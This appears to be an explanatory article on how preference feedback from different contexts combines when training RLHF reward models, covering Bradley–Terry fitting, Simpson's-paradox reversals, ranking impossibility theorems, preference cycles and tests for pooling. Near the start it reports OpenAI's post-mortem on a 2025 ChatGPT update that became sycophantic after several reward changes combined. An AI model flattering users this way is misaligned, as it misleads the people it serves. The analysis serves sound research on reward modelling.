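# Combining human preference feedback from different contexts to train a reward model

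## Preference feedback, reward models and what it means for feedback to add up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, so that its answers suit the people who use it. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, with preferred responses scoring higher. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

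Developers collect choices because many requests have no correct answer to check against. For example, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Choices are also easier to give than scores. Most people can say which poem they like more, but few could score each out of 100 and mean the same thing by the score a week later.

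Preference judgments rarely all come from the same conditions. One group of annotators looks for helpful answers and another for harmful ones, and the wording of the question and the models that write the responses also vary. Merging everything gives more data, but signals that work well alone can work badly together. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a post-mortem on an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, lists several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The episode isn't a clean test of merged feedback because so many things changed at once, but it shows why it is useful to know how feedback signals combine.

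### From a choice to a number

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Zermelo had players in mind. Each player has a hidden strength, and the chance that one beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. For a language model the players are responses. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x, and let the strength be e raised to that reward. Then

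P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a preference rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Conversely, the gap for a preference rate p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices follow this formula. Every response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response then looks better. The formula follows if the difference between an annotator's two biases has a standard logistic distribution across annotators. Under these assumptions, the randomness is disagreement among annotators, so the rewards describe a particular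 population of annotators and may differ for another.

The reward model is fitted by minimising a loss that is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. For each judgement, the loss is −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If the model scores A above B by 2.20, an annotator who picks A adds 0.11 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 2.30. If 100 people judge this pair and 90 pick A, the slope of the total loss with respect to the gap is 100 × (σ(gap) − 0.90), which is zero when the predicted rate of choosing A equals the observed 90%.

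When there are many pairs, a single reward function may not be able to match the observed preference rate on every one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the loss then brings the predicted rates as close as possible to the observed ones on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The average weights each pair by how often people compared it. These frequencies, which don't depend on which option people preferred, make up the comparison distribution.

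Lambert explains that developers take an existing language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons only once, since further passes tend to overfit. The reward model then scores responses in place of human judges. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two uses of these scores at the AI company Anthropic. In reinforcement learning, the reward was the score minus a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. In rejection sampling, the language model usually wrote 16 candidate responses, and Anthropic used the scores to choose which one to keep.

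Chatbot arenas use the same mathematics to rank whole AI systems. Each human choice counts as a match between two language models, and the fitted numbers determine their ranking. Bai and colleagues also report Elo scores, the scale used in chess, on which a reward gap of one unit corresponds to about 174 points. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas in reward modelling a typical response appears in only one comparison.

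### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant, such as 5, to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine these constants, no matter how many are collected.

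*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, gives a short proof of this. It also shows that the constants don't change the best policy (the language model that training aims for). Under the usual drift penalty with weight β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

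A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better than the second. The network's architecture and training run, not the human judgements, determine the overall level of its scores on each prompt. Developers who want a fixed zero have to choose one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT team shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero.

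The same freedom can exist within one prompt. Suppose annotators compared A with B, and C with D, but never compared a response from one pair with a response from the other. Raising the rewards for C and D by the same amount changes no prediction about the comparisons that took place, so the data don't determine the gap between A and C. A batch of judgements on B against C would make it possible to estimate that gap. In general, one can estimate the gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them. Even then, the estimate may not be finite. If A wins all its comparisons, a larger reward for A always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for finite estimates, which Ford proved in 1957. However one splits the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other.

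Most reward-model data fail this condition badly. When each response appears in only one comparison, N responses yield N/2 isolated pairs. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 linked pairs. Comparisons that share no response are linked only through the network. It scores every response with the same parameters, so whatever fits one pair carries over to responses that the network represents in a similar way. This extrapolation works well enough to have become standard practice, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that the inference is underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

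Pukdee and colleagues measure this problem with a connectivity degree, which is low when two reward functions could nearly agree on all the pairs that annotators compared and still disagree about the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, including UltraFeedback, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback. Two datasets weighted towards safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test and reached 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78%. UltraFeedback itself reached 82%, with less connectivity than SHP but larger reward gaps. This pattern matches the theory's predictions, but four datasets are thin evidence.

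### Contexts and feedback sets

A *context* is the set of conditions under which someone gave a judgement: who judged, what instructions they followed, which prompts and responses they saw, in what format, and when. A *feedback set* is a collection of judgements from one context. *Pooling* means merging feedback sets and fitting one model to the combined data.

Bai and colleagues gathered two sets of feedback for one assistant, with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in the first batch. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, so anyone merging the sets must first reverse those labels. The prompts also differed, and because each conversation continued from the chosen response, helpfulness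 conversations tended to improve while harmlessness conversations tended to get worse.

How finely to divide contexts is a matter of judgement. The helpfulness data alone came in three batches: the original 44,000 comparisons, 52,000 on responses that had survived rejection sampling, and 22,000 on responses from models already trained by reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on everything predicted 74%, 70% and 67% of held-out choices in the three batches, which fits the idea that good responses are harder to tell apart. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during collection. More generally, format and date belong in the definition of a context because, according to Lambert, the way options are displayed influences what people prefer, and preferences can shift as someone labels many examples in a row.

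The two sets conflict. Reward models trained on only one of them scored far below the 50% expected by chance on the other. But models trained on a mixture did well on both, especially large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may in effect classify the conversation first and then score it by the matching standard. This is possible because a request for cooking advice looks different from a request for help with a bank robbery, and rewards for different prompts don't have to be consistent with each other.

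The conflict can't be avoided this way when the prompts and responses are the same. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. The refusal ranks higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. A single reward model can't match both rankings, because the difference between the two responses' rewards can't be both positive and negative. Dai and colleagues fitted a separate model to each set of rankings. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released a larger collection of 166,800 preference judgements, which covers three contexts for the same kind of material. Some judgements are about helpfulness, some are about harmlessness, and some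 weigh the two against each other in a single choice.

A response marked "chosen" can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a safety check of two public datasets by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two responses and often both were bad. In HH-RLHF, the public release of the Anthropic data, it classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, since many had been rejected for being unhelpful. Only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Comparisons can't show which responses are safe because they give only the difference between two scores, with no fixed zero point. Dai and colleagues added a zero point by also having every response labeled safe or unsafe. Their loss treats each label as a comparison with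 an imaginary response that scores zero, on the border between safe and unsafe.

### Three senses of adding up

The reward gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, because r(B) cancels. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, each gap is about 2.20 and the gap between A and C is about 4.39, so the model predicts that A will beat C 98.8% of the time even if nobody has compared them. Fitted rewards always add up this way, but people's preferences may not. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the standard counterexample, where each option beats one and loses to the other, so no list of scores can reproduce the pattern.

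Losses add across feedback sets. The loss is a sum over judgements, so the loss on a union is the loss on the first set plus the loss on the second. Bai and colleagues used this directly, training on

L(helpfulness) + λ · L(harmlessness),

with λ between 1 and 10 to make up for the smaller number of harmlessness comparisons. At λ = 1 this is ordinary pooling. Raising λ to 10 cost their smallest model 7.4% in helpfulness accuracy and their largest only 1.5%.

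The fitted rewards, however, do not add or average, as an example with two responses shows. Suppose 100 people in each of two contexts compare answers A and B to a medical question. Those asked about helpfulness prefer A 90 times. Those asked about harmlessness find the answers equally harmless and split 50 to 50. In the combined data, A wins 140 of 200 judgements.

| | A preferred to B | Reward gap |
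|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness set | 90% | 2.20 |
| Harmlessness set | 50% | 0.00 |
| Average of the two gaps | 75% | 1.10 |
| Fit to the union | 70% | 0.85 |

Pooling the data averages the preference rates, but the gap is a nonlinear function of the rate, so the pooled data give a gap of 0.85, while the average of the two separate gaps is 1.10. At 1.10, the helpfulness loss has a slope of −15 and the harmlessness loss has a slope of +25, so shrinking the gap reduces the total loss. At 0.85, the slopes are −20 and +20, which cancel. A weighted average of the gaps would equal 0.85 with 39% of the weight on helpfulness, but finding that weight requires fitting the pooled data first. If the helpfulness judges had been unanimous, their gap would be infinite, as would any average that included it, while the pooled data would give a 75% rate and a gap of 1.10.

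Reinforcement learning can magnify this small discrepancy. With a drift penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(gap/0.1), so the two gaps lead to odds that differ by a factor of about twelve. A gap of 0.85 describes a judgement drawn at random from the union, while a gap of 1.10 is the midpoint between two standards. Neither is the true gap, and which one a developer should want, or whether to prefer another summary such as the Borda count, depends on what the ranking is for.

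From here on, *non-additivity* means only that adding or averaging the rewards fitted to each feedback set does not, in general, give the rewards or the ranking fitted to the union of those sets.

With a third response, pooling can break the chain rule in the data. Suppose the helpfulness judges also prefer B to C 90% of the time and A to C 98.8% of the time, while the harmlessness judges remain indifferent. Each set fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In the union, the rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 74% for A over C. But the first two rates imply 84% for the third under that model, so no single reward function matches all three. If people compared each pair equally often, the best fit misses every rate, predicting 66%, 66% and 79%.

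Statisticians call such a union a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. *MiCRo* (2025), a paper on personalised preference learning, starts from the premise that a single reward function systematically underfits data of this kind. Separating the data afterwards is not always possible. According to Fang and colleagues, researchers have proved that different mixtures can produce identical comparison data, although with two components and at least five items, all compared with one another, the mixture can be recovered in all but exceptional cases. A developer who merges two sets without keeping a record of each judgement's source may therefore lose information that no later analysis can restore.

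With only two responses, the pooled gap stays between the gaps of the separate sets. With three or more, the fit also depends on how often people compare each pair. If people had rarely compared A with C, the predictions above would move towards 70%, 70% and 84%. When the sets differ in which pairs they contain, pooling can cause a reversal, where the pooled ranking puts B above A even though the ranking from every separate set puts A above B.

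## How combined feedback can contradict the sets it came from

A reversal can occur even if every judge answers honestly and every label is correct. It may happen because people in a favourable context judged one response more often than another, or because one response was compared with weaker alternatives. Even without such imbalances, majorities in the combined data can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a reward model that is too simple for the data can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one everyone prefers.

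### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Suppose novices and specialists judge three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. Every judgement compares C with either A or B, so nobody compares A with B directly. Most novices find C confusing, while most specialists like it.

| | A preferred to C | B preferred to C |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Specialists | 5 of 20 (25%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
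| Pooled | 95 of 120 (79%) | 49 of 120 (41%) |

B wins a larger share of its comparisons than A in both groups, but in the pooled data A wins 79% and B only 41%. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces all these rates exactly, because A and B have only one opponent each. B's reward is higher than A's by 0.75 in the fit to the novices' judgements and by 0.25 in the fit to the specialists'. In the pooled fit, A's reward is higher by 1.71.

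The reversal happens because the two groups contributed different shares of the judgements on A and B. A pooled rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by how many judgements each group gave. Novices gave 100 of the 120 judgements on A but only 20 of the 120 on B, so A's pooled rate mostly reflects the group that disliked C. If all four cells of the table count equally, which is the idea behind reweighting data before training, B leads again, with 62.5% against A's 57.5%.

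Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, define it as a clear preference that appears in both groups but reverses or disappears when the groups are combined. One of their examples uses Covid-19 data up to a certain date, when the overall fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, although it was lower in Italy within every age group.

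They also prove that the paradox requires three conditions. In the example, A's rate must differ between the two groups, B's rate must differ between them too, and A and B must have different numbers of comparisons in at least one group. The last condition is necessary because, with equal numbers, a response that wins more often in each group has more wins in total, out of the same total number of comparisons. The first two conditions mean that uneven counts alone can't cause the paradox. If novices and specialists had shared the same rewards, A and B would each have had the same rate in both groups, apart from sampling noise, and it wouldn't have mattered which group judged which response.

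The pooled order has no obvious use in this example because it doesn't describe any audience. B does better than A against C among novices, among specialists, and in any mix of the two, as long as the mix is the same for both answers. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay argue that in general either the combined table or the separate ones can be right, depending on the question. But a developer's decision about which judges see which responses carries no information about quality, so there is little reason to let it affect the ranking.

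Few prompts receive 240 judgements, but the same problem could arise with judgements spread over many prompts, because a reward model applies what it learns to similar responses. A, B and C could then be kinds of response, such as a bulleted list, a short paragraph and a long essay. If novices judged most of the lists and specialists most of the short paragraphs, the model could learn to favour lists for the same reason that A came out ahead of B.

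Collecting more data doesn't necessarily settle whether the paradox is present. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay construct a growing dataset in which the paradox appears, vanishes, reappears in the opposite direction and vanishes again, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. A developer who finds no reversal in the first batch of feedback would have to check again after adding the second.

### Unequal opponents

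Giving every response the same number of comparisons rules out the case in the table above, but reversals can still occur. The example below has four responses and two feedback sets, with 100 judgements on each pair that a set contains. Each entry gives the first response's wins, then the second's.

| Pair | First set | Second set | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51:49 | none | 51:49 |
| A and C | none | 10:90 | 10:90 |
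| A and D | 50:50 | 51:49 | 101:99 |
| B and C | 50:50 | 10:90 | 60:140 |
| B and D | none | 50:50 | 50:50 |
| C and D | 50:50 | none | 50:50 |

Every response appears in 200 comparisons in each set. The Bradley–Terry fit to the first set puts A above B by a reward gap of 0.03, because A narrowly won their direct comparison and all the other results were even. The fit to the second set also puts A above B by 0.03, because A and B did equally badly against C but A did slightly better than B against D. The fit to the union puts B above A by 0.11, with rewards of −0.334 for A, −0.220 for B, 0.635 for C and −0.080 for D.

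Readers can check these numbers without a computer search, because at the best fit each response's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. A won 162 of its 400 pooled comparisons. With the rewards above, A's expected wins are 47.2 against B, 27.5 against C and 87.3 against D, which add up to 162. The same sum for B is 159, which is also its actual number of wins.

A won slightly more often than B, but against easier opponents. B faced C 200 times, while A faced C 100 times and D 100 times. In the first set this made no difference, because C looked no better than D. But the second set contains strong evidence that C is the best of the four. When the sets are combined, that evidence also affects how the first set's results are interpreted, so B's 50 wins in 100 against C become impressive.

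The leads of 51 to 49 are far too small to establish from 100 judgements, but the reversal doesn't depend on small samples, because multiplying every count by a thousand would leave the fitted rewards exactly the same. The example does depend on a real difference between the contexts. B and C split evenly in the first set, whereas C won 90% of the time in the second.

Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with another ranking method would not avoid the problem, at least for methods that take the strength of opponents into account. Csató (2018) proves this in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*. The proof concerns sports results but applies equally to responses. It uses two requirements.

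*Order preservation* applies when two sets cover the same responses and every response has the same number of comparisons. If response A ranks at least as high as response B in both sets, it must rank at least as high in the union, and strictly higher if it ranks strictly higher in either set.

*Self-consistency* requires a response to rank higher than another if it had better results against equally strong opponents, or the same results against stronger ones. Two responses with the same results against equally strong opponents must rank equally. The ranking method's own scores determine how strong the opponents are, which explains the name.

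Csató's theorem is that no scoring method satisfies both requirements on all possible data. The proof uses a simpler version of the table above:

1. In the first set, A and B, A and D, B and C, and C and D all draw. Self-consistency makes all four responses level. If B were above A, for example, D would also be above C, since B and D have identical records, as do A and C. A would then have the same results as B against stronger opponents, and so would have to be above B, which is a contradiction.
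2. In the second set, A and B both lose to C and both draw with D. A and B have the same results against the same opponents, so they are level. C did better than D against the same opponents, so C is above D.
3. Order preservation now requires that A and B be level in the union, and that C be above D.
4. In the union, A has one loss to C and draws with B, D and D. B has one loss to C and draws with A, C and D. If A and B are level, the only difference between these records is that B drew with C where A drew a second time with D. C is stronger than D, so self-consistency puts B above A, which contradicts step 3.

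The earlier table gives A a tiny advantage in each set, so A leads in both instead of tying. It also replaces outright losses with 10:90 so that all the rewards stay finite.

The Bradley–Terry fit is self-consistent, so it must sometimes break order preservation. It is self-consistent because each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. If B matched A's results against stronger opponents but didn't receive a higher reward, B would have fewer expected wins than A, although both had won equally often. In *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, Chebotarev and Shamis (1997) prove a general version of this. When every source compares every pair, a method is self-consistent exactly when its scores solve a system of equations that balance each item's results against its own score and its opponents' scores. Their examples include Zermelo's equations for the Bradley–Terry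 model.

Ranking by the number of wins, by contrast, preserves order when every response has the same number of comparisons, because win counts add across sets. In the pooled table, A stays ahead of B by 162 wins to 159. But this method counts a win over a weak response as much as a win over a strong one. Csató shows that methods that score each set first and then combine the scores also break self-consistency if they treat all responses and all sets alike.

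The theorem shows only that, for every method, some data produce a contradiction. Csató notes that this doesn't make any method work badly all the time. The proof also involves only a broken tie. In the worked case, the Bradley–Terry fit overturns a lead, but that lead was only 0.03. Still, self-consistency is a weak requirement, so an unreasonably strict definition can't explain the result. A method can meet the requirement without ranking all responses level, even when every comparison is a draw.

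Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, study a stronger requirement called separability, which drops the condition about equal numbers of comparisons. If the fits to two datasets both put A above B, so must the fit to their union. They show that the Bradley–Terry model and a wide class of similar models violate this requirement, and they don't regard their counterexamples as pathological. A reversal could matter in one application they discuss, in which researchers asked crowdworkers which of two patients should receive a kidney, pooled the answers, fitted a single Bradley–Terry model and used the result to help set priorities in a kidney-exchange algorithm. Reversals are also possible on public leaderboards of AI systems, where some pairs are compared far more often than others.

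### Preference cycles

In the cases so far, the sets agreed about A and B. When sets disagree, pooling them can produce preferences that no ranking matches. Suppose three equally large groups judge three responses. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In the pooled data, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

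If people compare each pair equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. A tie is a defensible summary of three equal groups, but the fitted model then predicts a 50% split on every pair, even though every pair has a two-to-one majority. It would make the same predictions if nobody had a preference.

The tie also depends on how often each pair is compared. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this example to show how the choice of pairs can determine the winner. If nobody compares A with C, the model is trained only on the majorities for A over B and for B over C. Each gives a reward gap of 0.69, so A gets the highest reward.

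| Pair left out | Fitted order | Predicted rate for first over last | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All level | 50% | not applicable |
| A and C | A, B, C | 80% | 33% |
| A and B | B, C, A | 80% | 33% |
| B and C | C, A, B | 80% | 33% |

Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore make any of the three responses win without changing anyone's preferences. In each of the last three rows, the model fits the two observed pairs perfectly, so testing it on held-out judgements of the same pairs would not reveal the problem.

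The groups don't have to be equal in size. Pásztor and colleagues show that the majorities form a cycle whenever each of the three groups makes up less than half of the judges. If the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, then 65% of judges prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, B wins 55% of its comparisons, A 52.5% and C 42.5%, so the fitted order is B, A, C. The reward model scores B above A even though 65% of judges prefer A, because B's larger majority over C outweighs its loss to A.

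Replacing the logistic function with another formula doesn't solve the problem. The training loss for the Bradley–Terry model with a free reward for each response is convex, so fitting can't get stuck in a second-best solution. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with a convex loss can express a cycle. They propose a model that gives each item several numbers instead of one and decides each comparison by a majority vote across them. With three numbers per item, it can reproduce any preference rates among three items, but fitting it can get stuck in a second-best solution.

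Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found cycles in human feedback and in judgements by language models. Their approach replaces the single reward with two models. The first writes a response, and the second is given that response and trained to write one that people would prefer. When preferences form a cycle, the second model can always find an improvement, and repeated rounds move through all the responses in the cycle. This is useful if the user can pick a response that suits them, but it doesn't rank the responses.

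### Reward models that are too simple

If every source prefers one response to another, the combined ranking should agree, a requirement economists call Pareto optimality. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model meets a version of this requirement as long as each response's reward can take any value. In their version, if response A wins most of its comparisons with response B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, the fitted model can't rank B above A. If it did, swapping their rewards would lower the loss, so the fit wouldn't have been the best one.

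Reward models compute rewards from features of the text, so they can't set each response's reward independently, and this restriction can break the guarantee. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of fixed features. A developer gets a linear reward by freezing a language model and training only the last layer on top of it. They prove that a linear reward can rank one response below another even when every source prefers the first. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and for a broad class of other convex losses.

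A version of their example with two invented features, length and accuracy, shows how this happens. Response A has two more units of length and one more unit of accuracy than response C, and response B has one more unit of each than C. Two thirds of the judges value length and accuracy equally, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The remaining third care only about brevity, so they rank them C, B, A. The judges compare every pair equally often.

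The judges split 67 to 33 on each pair, and the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, at 0.94 for A, 0.47 for B and 0 for C. Length alone reproduces this spacing, with a weight of 0.47 per unit. The fitted weight on accuracy is therefore exactly zero, although two thirds of the judges care about accuracy as much as about length. Those judges' choices show only how they rank the responses, not how much they like each one, and the minority's opposite choices make the fitted rewards evenly spaced.

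C′ is a near-copy of C that is 0.001 units shorter and 0.002 units more accurate. The majority prefers C′ because it gains more in accuracy than it loses in length. The minority prefers it because it is shorter. But the reward model gives positive weight to length and none to accuracy, so it scores C′ below C.

Adding judgements of C′ against C to the training data doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Ge and colleagues include near-copies of all three responses and let everyone compare all the responses. C and C′ have such similar features that, with any moderate weights, the model predicts a rate close to 50% for that pair. The loss from ranking the pair the wrong way round is barely larger than from ranking it correctly, so the comparisons between very different responses determine the weights.

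*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates this construction, with the same two-to-one ratio between accuracy gained and length lost. The simulation uses 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair, with thirty random runs at each size. It also tests an alternative rule by Ge and colleagues, which considers only rankings that the linear model can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences. Among these, the rule favours responses that beat the most others by majority vote. It respected the unanimous preference in every run. However, as the data grew, the two methods' top-ranked responses became equally bad for the minority. In this example, at least, avoiding the Pareto failure corrected the order of two responses without improving the one that a developer would use.

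Real reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but the failure can still occur if the amount of flexibility is fixed in advance. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. They also prove it for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters.

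The sources of feedback can be groups of people or written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In the polynomial construction, one source has two thirds of the votes and judges only the first of two qualities, while the other judges only the second. All the responses except one lie on a pattern in which a gain in the first quality comes with a larger loss in the second. The majority's favourites therefore have the lowest total quality, and a reward that penalises the total fits the data as well as rewards chosen separately for each response could. With enough responses, eight for degree 2 or fourteen for degree 3, no other polynomial of the chosen degree fits as well. These counts include the exception, which is a near-copy of another response but slightly better in both qualities. Both sources prefer it to the original, but the fitted reward scores it lower because its total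 quality is higher.

Hollender and Kraiczy first fix the size of the model and then construct data that a model of that size can't fit correctly. A larger model could fit the same data correctly. Their proofs therefore don't show that a given large reward model, trained on ordinary feedback, will contradict unanimous preferences. Neither Hollender and Kraiczy nor Ge and colleagues measured how often that happens.

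Hollender and Kraiczy show that a reward model can contradict its feedback even when all of it comes from one source. In their example, the reward is linear and its weights can't exceed a fixed overall size. The source cares mostly about the second feature, but two of the three comparisons are between responses that differ widely in the first. The best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature and gets the third comparison wrong. They suggest that disagreement between several sources has a similar effect, because fitting penalises large rewards when some people will reject whichever response has the higher one. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, spreading comparisons evenly over all directions in feature space restores Pareto optimality for linear rewards, which makes dataset design a possible remedy.

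### When the order is safe

Pooling can't reverse an order on which the sets agree if all the sets cover the same responses, every pair of responses is compared equally often within each set, and the model can set each response's reward independently of the others. The sets may differ in size.

The proof takes two steps. Suppose a set contains n comparisons of every pair. Because expected wins equal actual wins at the best fit, the number of wins for A is

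wins(A) = n × the sum of σ(r(A) − r(X)) over all other responses X.

If r(A) is greater than r(B), the model gives A a higher chance than B of beating any third response. It also gives A more than an even chance of beating B. Every term in the sum is therefore larger for A, so A must have more wins. If the two rewards are equal, so are the numbers of wins. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

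Second, win counts add when the sets are combined. If one set has n comparisons of every pair and another has m, the union has n + m comparisons of every pair, so the first step also applies to the union. A response that has more wins than another in each set has more wins in total, and therefore a higher reward in the pooled fit.

The argument also works under a weaker condition. The order of two particular responses is preserved if, within each set, both were compared equally often with each of the other responses. The earlier cases went wrong because they did not meet this condition. Novices compared A with C 100 times but B with C only 20 times. In the first set of the four-response example, A was compared with D but not C, and B with C but not D.

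In *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, Csató (2018) calls data *balanced* if every response has the same number of comparisons, and *round-robin* if every pair of responses is compared the same number of times. Balance alone doesn't guarantee order preservation, as the four-response example shows, but a round-robin does. A round-robin also removes the conflict between order preservation and self-consistency. Chebotarev and Shamis point out that win counts are self-consistent when the comparisons are complete, because all responses then face essentially the same opponents.

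A developer can arrange a round-robin by having every source rank the same list of responses in full, since a full ranking contains exactly one comparison of each pair. InstructGPT's labelers ranked full lists, but the guarantee would also require the labelers in each context to rank the same lists. The guarantee does not apply to the more common kind of dataset, in which each response appears in a single comparison. It also does not cover simple reward models, since the example with length and accuracy was a round-robin.

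Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the order of responses on which the sets agree, not the reward gaps between those responses. If the sets disagree about two responses, their order in the union depends on how many comparisons each set contributes and how large its majorities are. If one set is included three times and another once, the first can determine the order, even if the developer didn't mean to give its context three times the weight.

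## Finding out how feedback sets differ and whether they can be pooled

Before pooling feedback sets, a developer can find out how much they differ by listing what changed between the contexts, checking that the sets share enough material to compare, and then running a statistical test. The test comes last because its result means little if the sets have nothing in common.

### What changed between the contexts

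A list of differences between feedback sets should cover who judged the responses, what criterion they used, whether they rated responses or chose between them, what language they worked in, when they judged, and which models wrote the responses. Changing the criterion can reverse preferences, as it did between Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Preferences also vary with language, including in chatbot arena votes.

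Which model wrote the responses can also reverse a result. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but only one answer drew on stored information about the person. When GPT-5.2 wrote the answers, people preferred the personalised one 44% of the time and the plain one 35%, with the rest ties. When Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote them, people preferred the personalised one 31% of the time and the plain one almost 60%. The researchers assigned the model at random, so differences between participants are an unlikely explanation, though each figure is based on only a fraction of the study's 821 judgements.

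The format of the question also affects feedback, though less than the best-known figure suggests. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others picked the better response in each pair or called it a tie. The ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs, but they favoured opposite responses on only 14.2%. On about 45%, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. When GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both kinds of feedback, its ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps the human and GPT-3.5-Turbo disagreement rates.)

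Different people gave the ratings and made the choices, so some of the disagreement between the two is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and the choices agree 63% of the time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the format reduced agreement little beyond what changing the people would have done.

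The format people used to evaluate responses still seemed to affect which reward model looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the selected responses by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people evaluated them by rating, the choice-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0.

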